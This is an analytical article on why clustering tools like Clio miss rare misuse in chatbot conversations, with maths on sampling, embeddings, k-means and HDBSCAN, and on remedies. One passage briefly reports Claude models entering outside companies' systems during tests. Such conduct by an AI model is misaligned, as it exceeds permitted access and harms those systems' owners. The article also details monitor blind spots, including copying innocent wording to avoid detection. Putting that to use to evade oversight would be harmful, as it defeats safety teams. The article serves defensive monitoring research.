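Using a second language model to check cluster names is convenient, but its approval is weak evidence that the names are accurate. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), models sometimes rated themes as completely aligned with the text when people saw only partial alignment or none, and the models agreed with each other more than with people. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5, by then an old model, gave its top rating to topics about students, freedom, women and Russia, although people interpreted the four quite differently.

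Models also tend to lose distinctions when they choose a general term. In *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025), a language model sorted the errors in a pizza-ordering dataset. A human annotator had separated "Wrong topping" from "Wrong variables", but the model merged them as "Entity Mislabeling". That name covers both groups, but it is less useful than either original name to someone who has to fix the errors.

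### Clio's manual review

Names matter especially when analysts use them to set priorities. In *Can We Unmask the Underground?*, Hassane Amadou, Fouad and Motii (2026) cluster the users of three cybercrime forums and have a language model name each group, so that investigators can start with the most threatening ones. They evaluate the system with case studies and measures such as the silhouette score. The silhouette score does not depend on the names, and the case studies cover only selected groups.

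Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's names more systematically in 2024. They reviewed 5,904 assignments of conversations to 183 clusters, 100 from random Claude.ai conversations and 83 from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. The titles were accurate for 99% of the random clusters and 96% of the flagged ones. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. Many of these were near misses, such as a request to analyse a stock in a cluster about business case studies. Titles one level up in the hierarchy were accurate 95% of the time for random conversations and 99% for flagged ones.

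These are good results, but they rest on very few errors. At the base level, one of the 100 random clusters had a bad title, as did three of the 83 flagged clusters. With a sample of that size, the true accuracy for flagged clusters could plausibly be between 90% and 99%, and the gap between random and flagged clusters could be due to chance.

The usual fault in the flagged clusters was a title that described the harm too generically. A title such as "Write deceptive messages" would fit both romance scams and fake product reviews, which call for different investigations. The reviewers counted such titles as inaccurate, so the review partly tested whether titles are useful for safety, at least where harm was a cluster's main content.

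It was much less able to detect a few harmful conversations under an innocent title. The reviewers checked an average of 32 assignments per cluster. If those were random draws from a large cluster in which 2% of conversations were harmful, there would be a 52% chance that none of the 32 was harmful. Even if the reviewers found a harmful one, the title would still fit nearly everything else, so they could reasonably mark it as accurate.

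Mistakes in the summaries can also carry over into the names. In a separate check of 200 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues judged the summaries accurate for 93% of random conversations and 98% of flagged ones. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations left out some requests. They usually kept the more harmful ones, which a safety team most needs to see.

The models that wrote these summaries and names date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better.

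### What a sample of 50 can miss

Even an excellent model can't describe conversations that it isn't shown. Clio bases each name on 50 random summaries from the cluster. If 2% of a large cluster is harmful, the probability that none of the 50 summaries comes from a harmful conversation is

0.98^50 ≈ 0.36

So more than a third of the time, nothing in the sample would indicate harm. The table gives this probability for other shares of harmful conversations, and the sample size needed for a 95% chance of including at least one.

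| Harmful share of the cluster | Chance that 50 summaries include none | Summaries needed for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 78% | 598 |
| 1% | 61% | 299 |
| 2% | 36% | 149 |
| 5% | 8% | 59 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 29 |

A sample is somewhat more likely to include a harmful conversation when the cluster is small, because it covers a larger share of the cluster. In a cluster of 100 conversations where two are harmful, a sample of 50 misses both about 25% of the time.

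Larger samples are feasible, but they don't solve the whole problem. If 2% of a cluster's summaries are harmful, a sample of 50 that includes any harmful ones usually has only one or two. Clio's prompt asks for a name "reflective of most of the statements", so a model that follows it will leave the harmful requests out of the name. Showing the model every summary in the cluster wouldn't help, since 98% of them would still be harmless.

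The instruction is reasonable. If a cluster of 5,000 cover letters were called "Write fake job offers" because it contained 100 scams, the name would be false for nearly every member, and analysts would soon stop trusting names. The prompt also tells the model not to avoid harmful topics and to be specific about them, giving "Generate blog spam for gambling websites" as a good name. That helps when most of the cluster is spam. Tamkin and colleagues say that one of Clio's limitations is overly broad labels that obscure important subtopics.

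Choosing the sample differently can help with some hidden harms. *TopicMerge* (2026) describes a method that picks, for example, 32 members of a cluster that lie as far apart as possible, because texts near the centre may over-represent the main theme. A harmful conversation would be much more likely to enter such a sample if its summary is unusual, but not if the summary reads like an ordinary request. The system's naming prompt also asks for common themes, so an unusual text may still not affect the name.

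Unusual members can make a cluster's name less accurate. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) found that the titles of highly cited papers may give unreliable names because those papers are often unrepresentative of their clusters. A team that wants both accurate names and warnings about exceptions would do better to use one prompt to name the cluster from typical members and another to search a larger, more varied sample for anything that matters for safety. The second prompt's answer would appear beside the name.

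### Naming a cluster more than once

One way to check a cluster's name is to draw a fresh random sample from the cluster and have the model name it again without showing it the first name. If the names from ten samples are all versions of "write cover letters", the name doesn't depend on which members were sampled. If half mention cover letters and half mention university applications, the cluster probably contains both. At Clio's 2024 prices, naming every cluster ten times would cost about $37.50 per 100,000 conversations, which is less than the cost of summarising the conversations.

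Miller and Alexander (2024), in *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models*, propose scoring agreement among the names given to a cluster by the share that contain the most frequent word. They sorted 38,639 Twitter profile descriptions into ten clusters with each of three methods, and into ten random groups, then collected names from 39 people and 39 runs of ChatGPT. ChatGPT's names were more consistent than the people's, as one would expect from a single model.

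ChatGPT also named the random groups fairly consistently. All the profiles belonged to people who had mentioned Donald Trump, so political language was common in every group. Consistent names therefore mean little until an analyst compares them with names for random groups from the same corpus. The score can also understate consistency, because it counts synonyms such as "democrat" and "liberal" as disagreement.

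Naming a cluster repeatedly is unlikely to expose a small harmful minority. If 2% of a cluster's summaries are harmful, a sample of 50 contains five or more harmful ones only about 0.3% of the time. The chance of getting at least one such sample in ten namings is about 3%, so the name will probably stay the same.

A model may also miss the same feature every time it names a cluster. In Miller and Alexander's study, one cluster consisted of profiles written with emojis. ChatGPT named it after what the emojis were about, whereas people were better at noticing that the profiles all used emojis. For spam accounts that share a template, the evidence is the form of the requests, and ten names that all describe the subject would leave it out.

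Whether names alert analysts to harm needs a separate test. A team could show analysts only the names, have them choose which clusters to open, and count how many clusters with known misuse they pick. The grandparent messages would be a good test case, since the name "Write emotional messages to grandparents" would pass every check of coherence and accuracy.

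## Why small categories disappear

Naming clusters accurately only helps if a category gets a cluster, and small categories often don't. The reason depends on whether the category is rare, scattered or disguised.

A rare category can have too few members to form an obvious group. For example, perhaps a dozen people in a million ask how to copy the packaging of one heart medicine. Their requests resemble each other and little else, so collecting more conversations would make the group easier to find.

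A category is scattered if the embeddings of its members lie far apart. Several hundred managers might use a chatbot to cover up workplace accidents, some by asking it to rewrite an inspection log, others by asking for a letter to an insurer or advice on talking to a witness. An investigator would recognize all of these as one kind of misconduct, but their embeddings would lie in three different regions. A larger sample would add texts to each region without moving the regions closer together.

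Texts in a disguised category are mixed in with harmless texts that look the same. For example, people selling stolen bicycles ask for the same adverts as people selling their own, and a larger sample adds honest and dishonest adverts in the same proportion as before.

Many real categories are hard to find for several reasons at once. In an invented example, 1 conversation in 100,000 comes from someone who wants to hide a tracking tag in an ex-partner's car. Far more people ask about tags in cars for good reasons, such as fear of theft, and some ask because they suspect that someone is tracking them. The category is rare, partly disguised and a little scattered, and it can be lost at every stage of the pipeline.

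### Sampling

If a category has prevalence p, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. For the tracking requests and a sample of 100,000, this is

0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37

So the sample misses the category completely 37% of the time, although it contains one case on average. A single case can't form a cluster, so the table also gives the chance of getting at least ten.

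| Conversations sampled | Average number of cases | Chance of no case | Chance of ten or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% | 1 in 9 million |
| 300,000 | 3 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 0.005% | 54% |
| 2,000,000 | 20 | Almost none | 99.5% |

Tamkin and colleagues used samples of 500,000 to about 2.3 million conversations to study Claude's users and safety classifiers in 2024. If one in 100,000 conversations contained a particular kind of request, these samples would have contained between 5 and 23 such requests on average.

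The sampling method can lower these numbers. When Clio samples replies instead of conversations, short conversations are less likely to enter the sample. If people asking about hidden tags get two replies each and the average conversation has ten, their share of the sample falls to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be, or 1 in 500,000. Other conversations can't be selected. When Anthropic ran Clio on some API traffic for safety investigations, it left out certain accounts, including trusted organisations with "zero retention" agreements.

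Suppose the analyst takes a million conversations, sampled directly, and gets the average of ten cases.

### Summarising

Two of the ten requests might come near the end of long conversations about a divorce. Clio's summaries of such conversations sometimes leave out requests. They usually keep the more harmful ones, but the model has to identify the harm to do so. A question about where to put a tag so it doesn't rattle may look like a minor detail after two hours on custody and house prices.

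Tamkin and colleagues also warn that the summarising model can misread slang and miss sarcasm, implied meanings or recent news. This is a particular problem for new kinds of misuse, which may come with new vocabulary. If the model doesn't know users' nickname for a tag, its summary may describe something else.

Some plans can't be seen in any single conversation. A user who wants to track someone could ask one company's chatbot which parts of a car a mechanic rarely checks, and another company's chatbot how long a location tag's battery lasts. The summaries of both conversations would be accurate, but neither would mention tracking a person. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio might miss misuse spread over requests to different models.

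Say that eight of the ten summaries still mention a hidden tag.

### Embedding

The eight summaries now need to be close to each other and away from harmless ones. This is difficult because embeddings often reflect a text's topic and wording more strongly than what its writer wants.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured how close 11 embedding models place safe and unsafe versions of a prompt. They used 250 pairs of ten types. Since some models give high similarities to almost any two texts, they rescaled the scores:

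normalised similarity = (cos − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the model's average similarity for random pairs of prompts, so an average random pair scores 0 and identical texts score 1. Pairs that differed in the meaning of an ambiguous word averaged 0.42. Pairs that differed only in context, such as asking for the best way to steal a car in a video game or in real life, averaged 0.59. Historical questions, such as why Hitler attacked Poland and why he was right to, had the highest average, 0.64. The models did best when the changed word altered the subject, but in the tracking example the subject is the same for everyone.

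Kim and colleagues also had GPT-4 make five safe versions of each of 939 unsafe prompts by changing a few words. The average normalised similarity between an unsafe prompt and its closest safe version was between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the embedding model. Within one family of embedding models, larger models separated the pairs somewhat better.

An unsafe text that is very similar to a safe one ends up in the wrong cluster only if it is closer to safe texts than to others of its own kind. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this kind of comparison on political opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite statements from online debates twice, once with the same opinion in different words and once with the opposite opinion in much the same words. An embedding model passed if it placed the original closer to the version that shared its opinion.

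| Embedding model | Correct on 875 rewritten statements | Correct on real statements |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 48.3% | 65.2% |
| e5-large-v2 | 26.7% | 60.4% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 8.2% | 57.8% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 6.3% | 59.2% |

all-mpnet-base-v2, the model that Clio used in 2024, was wrong more than 90% of the time on the rewritten statements, compared with 50% for guessing.

Blair and colleagues explain the failure by splitting the similarity into two parts. Let a be the original statement, p the version with the same opinion and n the version with the opposite one. Then

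cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = Δ_S + Δ_T

where Δ_S comes from the few directions in the embedding that carry the opinion and Δ_T from all the others, which carry topic, wording and style. The model passes if the sum is positive. Cosine similarity counts both parts equally, so a large difference in wording outweighs a smaller difference in opinion. The opinion isn't missing from the embedding. In one example, plain cosine similarity was 0.82 for the version that agreed with the original and 0.87 for the one that disagreed. When Blair and colleagues kept only the directions that predicted people's votes on that topic, the scores became 0.99 and −0.74.

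These rewritten statements are deliberately hard, and they express opinions rather than intentions. On real statements, the models did better than chance because people who agree often use similar words. The same effect probably helps separate some misuse from innocent requests, since a scammer's requests may be worded differently from an honest seller's. But anyone who copies the wording of innocent requests to avoid notice recreates the hard case.

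Two other results support this. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in the words "very well". Their embeddings have a similarity of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raises the similarity to 0.98, though this is only one pair. *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026) tests the more general idea that a chatbot's response is safer the closer it lies to the average embedding of safe responses. Across four embedding models, closeness either predicted safety weakly or predicted the opposite, and simple features of style predicted safety better.

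Clio's summaries should help, because they state what the user wants. The summaries "hide a tracking tag in an ex-partner's car" and "protect a car against theft" may be easier to tell apart than the original messages. But the summary won't mention an ex-partner if the user doesn't.

A small category can also be scattered across several clusters. In *A Cascaded Unsupervised–Supervised NLP Pipeline for Detecting Accusatory Language in Public Procurement*, Torres, Riofrío and colleagues (2026) studied 5,005 comments on government contracts in Ecuador, of which 143 (about 3%) accused someone of corruption or a similar irregularity. They removed some very short and duplicate comments and divided the rest into four to six clusters. With embeddings from the language models LLaMA and RoBERTa, the cluster with the most accusations held only 31% to 51% of them. In one case, it held 33% of the accusations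 and 31% of all the comments, so it was hardly better than a random selection.

An older method, Word2Vec, did much better after training on the procurement comments. Its best cluster held 85% to 90% of the accusations, but 87% to 90% of its members were not accusations. Torres and colleagues point out that the LLaMA and RoBERTa versions weren't fully optimised for comparing sentences, so current embedding models might scatter the accusations less. Even so, the study shows how much the choice of embedding can matter. An analyst without labels wouldn't have known that one version had grouped the accusations together and another had scattered them.

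Features unrelated to content can also scatter a category. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) found that embeddings of political texts clustered by source, so tweets were separated from US Congress bills even when both were about the same theme. *Automatic generation of DRI Statements* (2025) clustered arguments about health care costs and got groups based mostly on keywords and names. Clio's summaries should reduce both effects, since they are short English texts and the model is told to leave out proper nouns. The model sometimes includes them anyway, as in one published summary that names the game Minecraft.

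In the example, suppose clustering puts six of the eight summaries with ordinary questions about tags in cars, and the other two, which focus on the break-up, with requests for relationship advice.

### k-means

k-means has a fixed number of centres, so a centre spent on a small group isn't available elsewhere. Suppose a cluster contains n ordinary texts and m harmful ones, and the algorithm can place a second centre there. It could cut the ordinary texts in half or separate the harmful ones. The better choice is whichever reduces J, the sum of squared distances to the centres, by more.

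Moving a centre to the mean of its points reduces J by the number of points times the square of the distance moved. This is enough to work out both savings:

1. **Cutting the ordinary texts in half.** Assume that the texts follow a normal distribution, a bell curve, along the direction in which they vary most, and let λ be their variance in that direction. The means of the two halves lie √(2λ/π) on either side of the old centre. The saving is n times the square of that distance, or (2/π)nλ.
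2. **Separating the harmful texts.** Let d be the distance between the mean of the harmful texts and the mean of the ordinary ones. A shared centre lies md/(m + n) from the ordinary mean and nd/(m + n) from the harmful one. Giving each group its own centre saves mnd²/(m + n), which is nearly md² if m is much smaller than n.

The harmful texts therefore get their own centre only if, roughly,

m > (2/π) × nλ / d²

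With n = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and d² = 0.5, the right-hand side is 127. The exact minimum is 129 harmful texts, and the example has six. These harmful texts are fairly distinct, because a squared distance of 0.5 between unit vectors means a cosine similarity of 0.75. If d² is 0.25, the minimum roughly doubles to 262.

The calculation assumes that nearly every text falls on the correct side of the border between the two centres. This is reasonable for d² = 0.5, because the border is then 0.35 from the ordinary mean, or at least 3.5 standard deviations. Only about two of the 10,000 ordinary texts should fall beyond it. The harmful texts can differ from one another as long as nearly all of them fall on their own side.

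The calculation also assumes that k-means finds the lowest J, which it often doesn't. If the second centre starts at a randomly chosen text, it has only a 1.3% chance of starting in a group of 129 harmful texts. Otherwise, the algorithm may end up splitting the ordinary texts in half, even though separating the harmful ones would give a lower J.

More clusters make it easier for a small group to get its own centre, because each cluster of ordinary traffic is smaller and there is less to gain from splitting it again. Tamkin and colleagues assume about 100 conversations per cluster in their cost estimate. With n = 100 and the other values unchanged, two harmful texts are enough. But if their summaries read like ordinary ones, d² will be much smaller than 0.5. At 0.1, the minimum is seven, so the six tracking requests stay in the ordinary cluster. Even with seven, up to six of the 100 ordinary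 texts could fall on their side of the border, which would make the new cluster nearly half harmless.

The bias towards equal sizes is well known. *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024) calls it the uniform effect and derives it for two clusters of sizes N₁ and N₂, where minimising J is the same as maximising

N₁ × N₂ × (distance between the centres)²

The product of the two cluster sizes is 25 million when 10,000 texts are split equally, but only 990,000 when they are split into 9,900 and 100. For the unequal split to score better, the squared distance between its cluster centers must be about 25 times as large.

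Xiong, Wu and Chen (2006), in *K-means clustering versus validation measures*, also found in experiments that k-means tends to produce clusters of fairly similar size whatever the true sizes are, with a standard deviation usually between 0.3 and 1.0 times the mean size. In the simulations reported in *Individual-heterogeneous sub-Gaussian Mixture Models* (2026), k-means misclassified fewer points as the groups became more equal. *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017) gives an example with one large group and two small ones. With the correct number of centres, three, k-means failed to recover the small groups. With six centres, it found both but split the large group into four.

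Clio's main accuracy test doesn't measure whether small categories are lost. Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 20 categories, then matched Clio's clusters to those categories and checked whether each conversation ended up in the right one. 94% did, as did 84% in a second set about harmful subjects. But the 20 categories averaged about 1,000 conversations each, so a pipeline could do equally well on this test and still lose every category with only ten conversations.

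### HDBSCAN

HDBSCAN can't form a cluster smaller than the minimum cluster size, even though it doesn't fix the number of clusters in advance. Analysts often set this minimum high. *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions using BERTopic* (2025), a study of conversations with language models, set it well above the default to produce broad topics.

A large study of Reddit shows how much a high minimum cluster size can hide. In *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, Yüce, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran BERTopic on 270,926 posts and comments about AI in education. They set the minimum to one five-hundredth of the corpus, or 541 texts. Their six runs differed in the number of topics requested. In five of them, HDBSCAN found the same six clusters, only five of which gave usable topics. The other run found 12 clusters.

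When the minimum cluster size grows in proportion to the corpus, collecting more data does not help small categories form clusters. If the minimum is 0.2% of the texts, a category below that share cannot form a cluster, whether the corpus has a hundred thousand texts or a hundred million. The tracking requests make up 0.001% of the texts, so they would have to become 200 times as common to reach the minimum.

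Even a category well above the minimum cluster size can disappear. Yüce and colleagues also ran the older topic model LDA, which gave them 17 usable themes. One of these, anxiety about careers and money, covered about 10% of the records they kept, or roughly 25,000 texts. That is more than 40 times the minimum size, yet BERTopic produced no matching topic, even in the run with 12 clusters. It did find a narrow topic that LDA couldn't separate, about law degrees, where "LLM" stands for Master of Laws. Those posts share a distinctive vocabulary, while people describe career worries in many different words. HDBSCAN builds clusters from dense regions, so a large but scattered category can disappear while a smaller, compact one survives.

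Lowering the minimum cluster size allows smaller clusters but may leave most texts in none. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) examined 20,040 posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, with a minimum of 15. HDBSCAN found 118 topics and classed 64.6% of the posts as noise. With a minimum of 500, *Tackling Social Bias against the Poor* (2025) found 142 topics in a collection of tweets and left about 42% of the tweets unassigned. Both studies left many texts without a topic, but they used different data and settings, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the minimum.

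People can still search the noise points. But if 64.6% of the million sampled conversations were noise, the tracking requests could be among 646,000 others. Some researchers then remove the noise category. In *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026), HDBSCAN first labelled 39.7% of comments and 49.9% of posts as noise, and a further step assigned all of them to the nearest topic. This is convenient for describing a whole corpus, but it discards the information that a text didn't fit any topic.

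### Hierarchies and attention

Suppose the tracking requests do get a cluster. At 100 conversations per cluster, a million conversations give 10,000 clusters. An analyst who spent five seconds reading each cluster's name would need about 14 hours, and would have to do it again for the next sample.

A hierarchy saves that time by hiding most of the names. With 10,000 base clusters and ten categories at the top, the average top category covers 1,000 clusters and 100,000 conversations. The six tracking requests are 0.006% of those conversations, so no accurate name for the category would mention them. The analyst would see a name like "Give advice on cars and transport" and would need some other reason to open the category.

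Much larger groups can also be hard to find from the top level of the hierarchy. In the test with artificial conversations, Clio put a significant fraction of the questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Tamkin and colleagues call this technically correct but acknowledge that the group has no single meaning. An analyst looking for political manipulation would probably not start there.

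Sorting or colouring the clusters by a safety score gives the analyst a better chance, but an average score can hide a small minority. Clio can rate each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it is. If the six tracking requests score 5 and the 94 harmless conversations in their cluster score 1, the cluster averages 1.24. When Tamkin and colleagues plotted these averages against the results of Anthropic's safety classifiers, they left out clusters below 1.75 to keep the chart readable. A cluster of 100 would need at least 19 conversations scoring 5 to appear on the chart if the rest scored 1. Anthropic's staff may use other cut-offs outside this published chart, but any cut-off on the average can miss a small harmful minority. The cluster's name is unlikely to help either, since it describes what most members have in common.

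Tamkin and colleagues write that better models or prompts might reduce Clio's poor grouping of rare topics, but they consider its failure to identify rare behaviour inherent in its design. Because Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, they write, it is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". Their example is a single case of extreme misuse, but Clio would probably also miss the ten people who want to track an ex-partner.

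## Methods for finding small categories

Ten requests for help tracking an ex-partner make up 0.001% of a million conversations. An analyst can raise that share by removing most of the harmless conversations before clustering the rest.

### Screening before clustering

A screen is a classifier or a prompted model that selects which texts go on to clustering. Suppose it has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It keeps nine of the ten tracking requests and about 10,000 of the other 999,990 conversations, so their prevalence becomes

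9 / (9 + 10,000) ≈ 1 in 1,100

instead of 1 in 100,000. For any rare category, the prevalence grows by a factor of roughly the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. At 100 conversations per cluster there are now 100 clusters instead of 10,000, and an analyst can read their names in about eight minutes instead of 14 hours.

The gain is probably smaller where it matters most, because the false positives aren't a random 1% of the traffic. If the million conversations include 500 innocent questions about tags in cars, a random 1% would be five of them, but a screen for stalking might well flag 100. The tracking requests would then make up 8% of the remaining conversations about tags in cars, up from 2%, which is a fourfold gain rather than a 90-fold one.

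Before the 2024 US election, Clio's yes-or-no screening question asked about the general subject of politics or voting rather than any particular abuse. This is a sensible way to look for unlisted harms, because the analyst only has to guess where misuse might occur, and clustering can show what form it takes. For the tracking requests, the question might be whether the conversation relates, even loosely, to finding out where someone is. The results would include many worried parents, but also a stalker with a plan that nobody had anticipated. Asking whether the user wants to track a partner secretly would flag fewer innocent people, but it would miss anyone who doesn't mention the partner.

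| Screen | Tracking requests kept, out of 10 | Other conversations kept | Prevalence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 999,990 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Strict (90% recall, 1% false positives) | 9 | 10,000 | 1 in 1,100 |
| Loose (99% recall, 10% false positives) | 9.9 | 100,000 | 1 in 10,100 |
| Blind to this harm (flags 1% of everything) | 0.1 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

A screen that can't detect a harm flags it no more often than ordinary traffic, so screening discards 99% of the cases without raising the harm's prevalence in what remains. The team would have to start with 100 million conversations to end up with ten cases. Screening therefore works well for unfamiliar forms of a familiar harm but badly for unfamiliar kinds of harm, which were the reason for clustering.

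False positives do less harm here than in a system that blocks users, so the screen can be fairly loose. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a similar arrangement for blocking harmful answers. A classifier that uses little compute checks every exchange and passes the ones it flags to a more accurate classifier that uses more compute. More false positives are acceptable from the first classifier because its flags lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

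Another option is to screen for something that the harm requires. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which Claude models had entered outside companies' systems during tests. This requires an internet connection, so a scan of about 481 million transcripts looked for signs of one, such as public web addresses. The scan selected 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe. An earlier, quicker search had led to the discovery of only three, because it missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. Better judgement about the transcripts it did examine would not have fixed that mistake.

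### Oversampling and re-clustering

A strict cut-off removes everything that the screen misjudges. Oversampling is gentler, since it keeps more of the suspicious conversations and fewer of the rest. An analyst could base it on Clio's 1-to-5 concern score, as in this invented example:

| Score | Conversations | Share kept | Conversations kept | Tracking requests kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
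| 4 or 5 | 2,000 | All | 2,000 | 6 out of 6 |
| 3 | 18,000 | 10% | 1,800 | 0.2 out of 2 |
| 1 or 2 | 980,000 | 1% | 9,800 | 0.02 out of 2 |

The tracking requests now have a prevalence of about 1 in 2,200. Keeping only scores of 4 and 5 would have given 1 in 333, so a strict cut-off is better for a harm that scores high. Oversampling is better when a harm is common but scores low. If 5,000 requests for fake reviews all score 1 or 2, the cut-off removes all of them, while oversampling keeps about 50, enough for a cluster. Oversampling helps very little with a harm that is both rare and low-scoring.

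Oversampling also distorts cluster sizes. To estimate how common a group is in the original traffic, the analyst has to weight each low-scoring conversation by 100 and each conversation with a score of 3 by 10.

Re-clustering takes one large group and divides it again, separately from the rest of the corpus. This helps because, in the earlier k-means calculation, a harmful group needed 129 members to get its own centre among 10,000 ordinary texts, but only two among 100. An analyst can get small clusters in one worrying area without reading thousands of extra cluster names from the rest of the corpus.

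Smaller clusters don't help much when the harmful summaries read like the harmless ones. The team should then summarise the group again with a more specific question, such as whose movements the user wants to know about and whether that person has agreed. The answers will have different embeddings from the original summaries, which may separate the stalkers from the owners of stolen cars. At Clio's 2024 prices, summarising and clustering 10,000 conversations again would cost about $5.

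The analyst still has to pick the right group to divide. Re-clustering one group also can't reunite a category that the first run split across several. And if a finer division does isolate the tracking requests, their cluster may be removed for falling below the minimum size that Tamkin and colleagues set to protect privacy.

### Rare category detection

Rare category detection relies on a person to judge texts, unlike the methods described so far, which use a model to assess what is harmful. A program picks a text, a person labels it as belonging to a known category or a new one, and the program uses that label to choose the next text. The aim is to show the person at least one example of every category with as few labels as possible. Someone reading a million conversations in random order would read about 91,000, on average, before finding the first of ten tracking requests.

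Dan Pelleg and Andrew Moore proposed a way to do this in *Active Learning for Anomaly and Rare-Category Detection* (2004). Their method uses a mixture model, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds of points and gives the probability of a point under each cloud. It repeats these steps:

1. Fit the mixture model to the data, using any labels collected so far.
2. Let each cloud in turn nominate the points that belong to it but fit it worst.
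3. Have a person label the nominated points.

Taking turns matters because if the program asked about the least probable points overall, the person could spend the whole budget on typing errors and other junk from one sparse part of the data. Pelleg and Moore report that their method could quickly find a few tens of interesting points among hundreds of thousands.

Poor fit is a bad clue when a small group sits in the middle of a crowded region, because its members fit in well with the points around them. Jingrui He and Jaime Carbonell addressed this case in *Nearest-Neighbor-Based Active Learning for Rare Category Detection* (2007). Their program counts each point's neighbours within a small radius and looks for places where the count changes sharply over a short distance. Suppose ordinary questions about tags in cars each have about 20 neighbours within the radius. If 12 near-identical tracking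 requests lie among them, each has those 20 plus the 11 others, or 31, while a question just outside the group still has about 20. Because of that drop, the program would select one of the 12 for a person to label. It would give lower priority to a busier part of the corpus where every text has about 50 neighbours, because the count there barely changes.

He and Carbonell counted how many labels each method needed before the person had seen every category:

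| Data | Smallest category | Random choice | Pelleg and Moore | He and Carbonell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,177 measurements of shellfish, 20 categories | 0.34% | 483 | 280 | 125 |
| 4,515 sensor readings from a space shuttle, 7 categories | 0.13% | 512 | 140 | 87 |

Labelling 87 or 125 items takes an afternoon, but the data in these tests was much easier to work with than chatbot traffic. The smallest category was at least 130 times as common as the tracking requests, and each record had only seven or nine numbers. In an embedding with hundreds of dimensions, the distances to near and far neighbours are more similar, so sharp changes in density are harder to detect. He and Carbonell's method also uses the expected size of the rare category to set its radius. A team looking for unknown misuse wouldn't know that size and would have to try several.

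Both methods need a category that is compact, or at least fits the main clusters badly. They also need someone who can recognise the category, and a reviewer might mislabel a question about where to put a tag so that it doesn't rattle as "car accessories". Another problem for a chatbot company is that a person has to read private conversations that nothing has flagged. A language model could do the first round of labelling, but the search would then tend to miss categories the model doesn't recognise.

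### Reviewing noise points

HDBSCAN leaves many texts out of its clusters as noise points. A new category may be among them, but it is hard to identify because texts become noise points for different reasons.

Some unassigned texts lie between clusters. In *ResearchStudio-Idea*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) clustered descriptions of the research strategies in 1,891 machine-learning papers. HDBSCAN left 902 papers (47.7%) unassigned. Raising the minimum cluster size from 10 to 40 reduced the number of clusters from 31 to six, but the unassigned share never fell below 39%. Zhao and colleagues argue that an unassigned paper often falls between clusters because it combines two or three strategies about equally, so they avoid calling these papers "noise". When they separately labelled papers by strategy, the most common number of strategies per paper was two. This makes their explanation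 plausible, though the count covers all the papers, not just the unassigned ones. A conversation about both a break-up and a tracking tag in a car could fall between clusters in the same way.

Others may hold content that no cluster covers. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CritLens*, built a tool that helps buyers discover what matters to them in product reviews. It gives every noise point x a score based on the most similar cluster centre c:

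novelty(x) = 1 − max cos(x, c), taken over all centres c

The tool calculates a text's novelty as one minus its cosine similarity to the closest cluster centre. This is the formula from first story detection, with clusters in place of earlier documents. A text with a similarity of 0.8 to two different centres has a novelty of only 0.2 and probably mixes two known subjects. A text with a similarity of 0.3 to its closest centre has a novelty of 0.7 and is a much better candidate for something new. The tool then rescales the scores so that a few extreme values don't dominate.

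A user of the tool selects a region of reviews, and a language model suggests criteria from those reviews to add to the user's list. In case studies and a test with eight participants, people adopted about one or two new criteria per round, so the existing list had missed things that buyers cared about. But the reviews that the list didn't cover included whole clusters as well as noise points, and the result doesn't show how much of the new content came from noise.

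For safety monitoring, it seems sensible to rank the points HDBSCAN labels as noise by novelty, then cluster the most novel ones again with a smaller minimum cluster size. Garbled text and unusual formatting would also rank highly, but an analyst could probably dismiss them quickly. A disguised category is a worse problem, because its texts lie in a dense region of harmless ones. HDBSCAN assigns them to a cluster, so the ranking never includes them.

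### Hierarchical summarisation

When small groups are hard to separate, a team can have a language model read and judge every interaction. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for a feature that lets Claude operate a computer. The researchers were worried about harms that appear only in aggregate. A single click on a website could come from a developer testing a page or from a "click farm" that defrauds advertisers, and a classifier given only that click can't distinguish the two.

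The system works in three stages:

1. A model summarises each interaction. The original can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, while the summary has a few hundred and records the user's intent and any real-world outcomes.
2. Hundreds of these summaries fit into one prompt, and a model turns them into a report, usually about a single user. The report describes the different kinds of use, analyses possible harms and cites representative interactions.
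3. The model assigns a harm level, which determines what staff review. They can start with the cited interactions instead of searching through everything.

The prompt lists harms with examples and includes an instruction to flag anything else that is overtly harmful. With this instruction, the system flagged attempts to buy explosive precursors and components, which the specification didn't explicitly mention, so such a system can go beyond its list. However, Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from known red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it), the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a little advertising spam, so the attempts presumably came from testers. Any language model would also recognise explosives as dangerous without having them listed.

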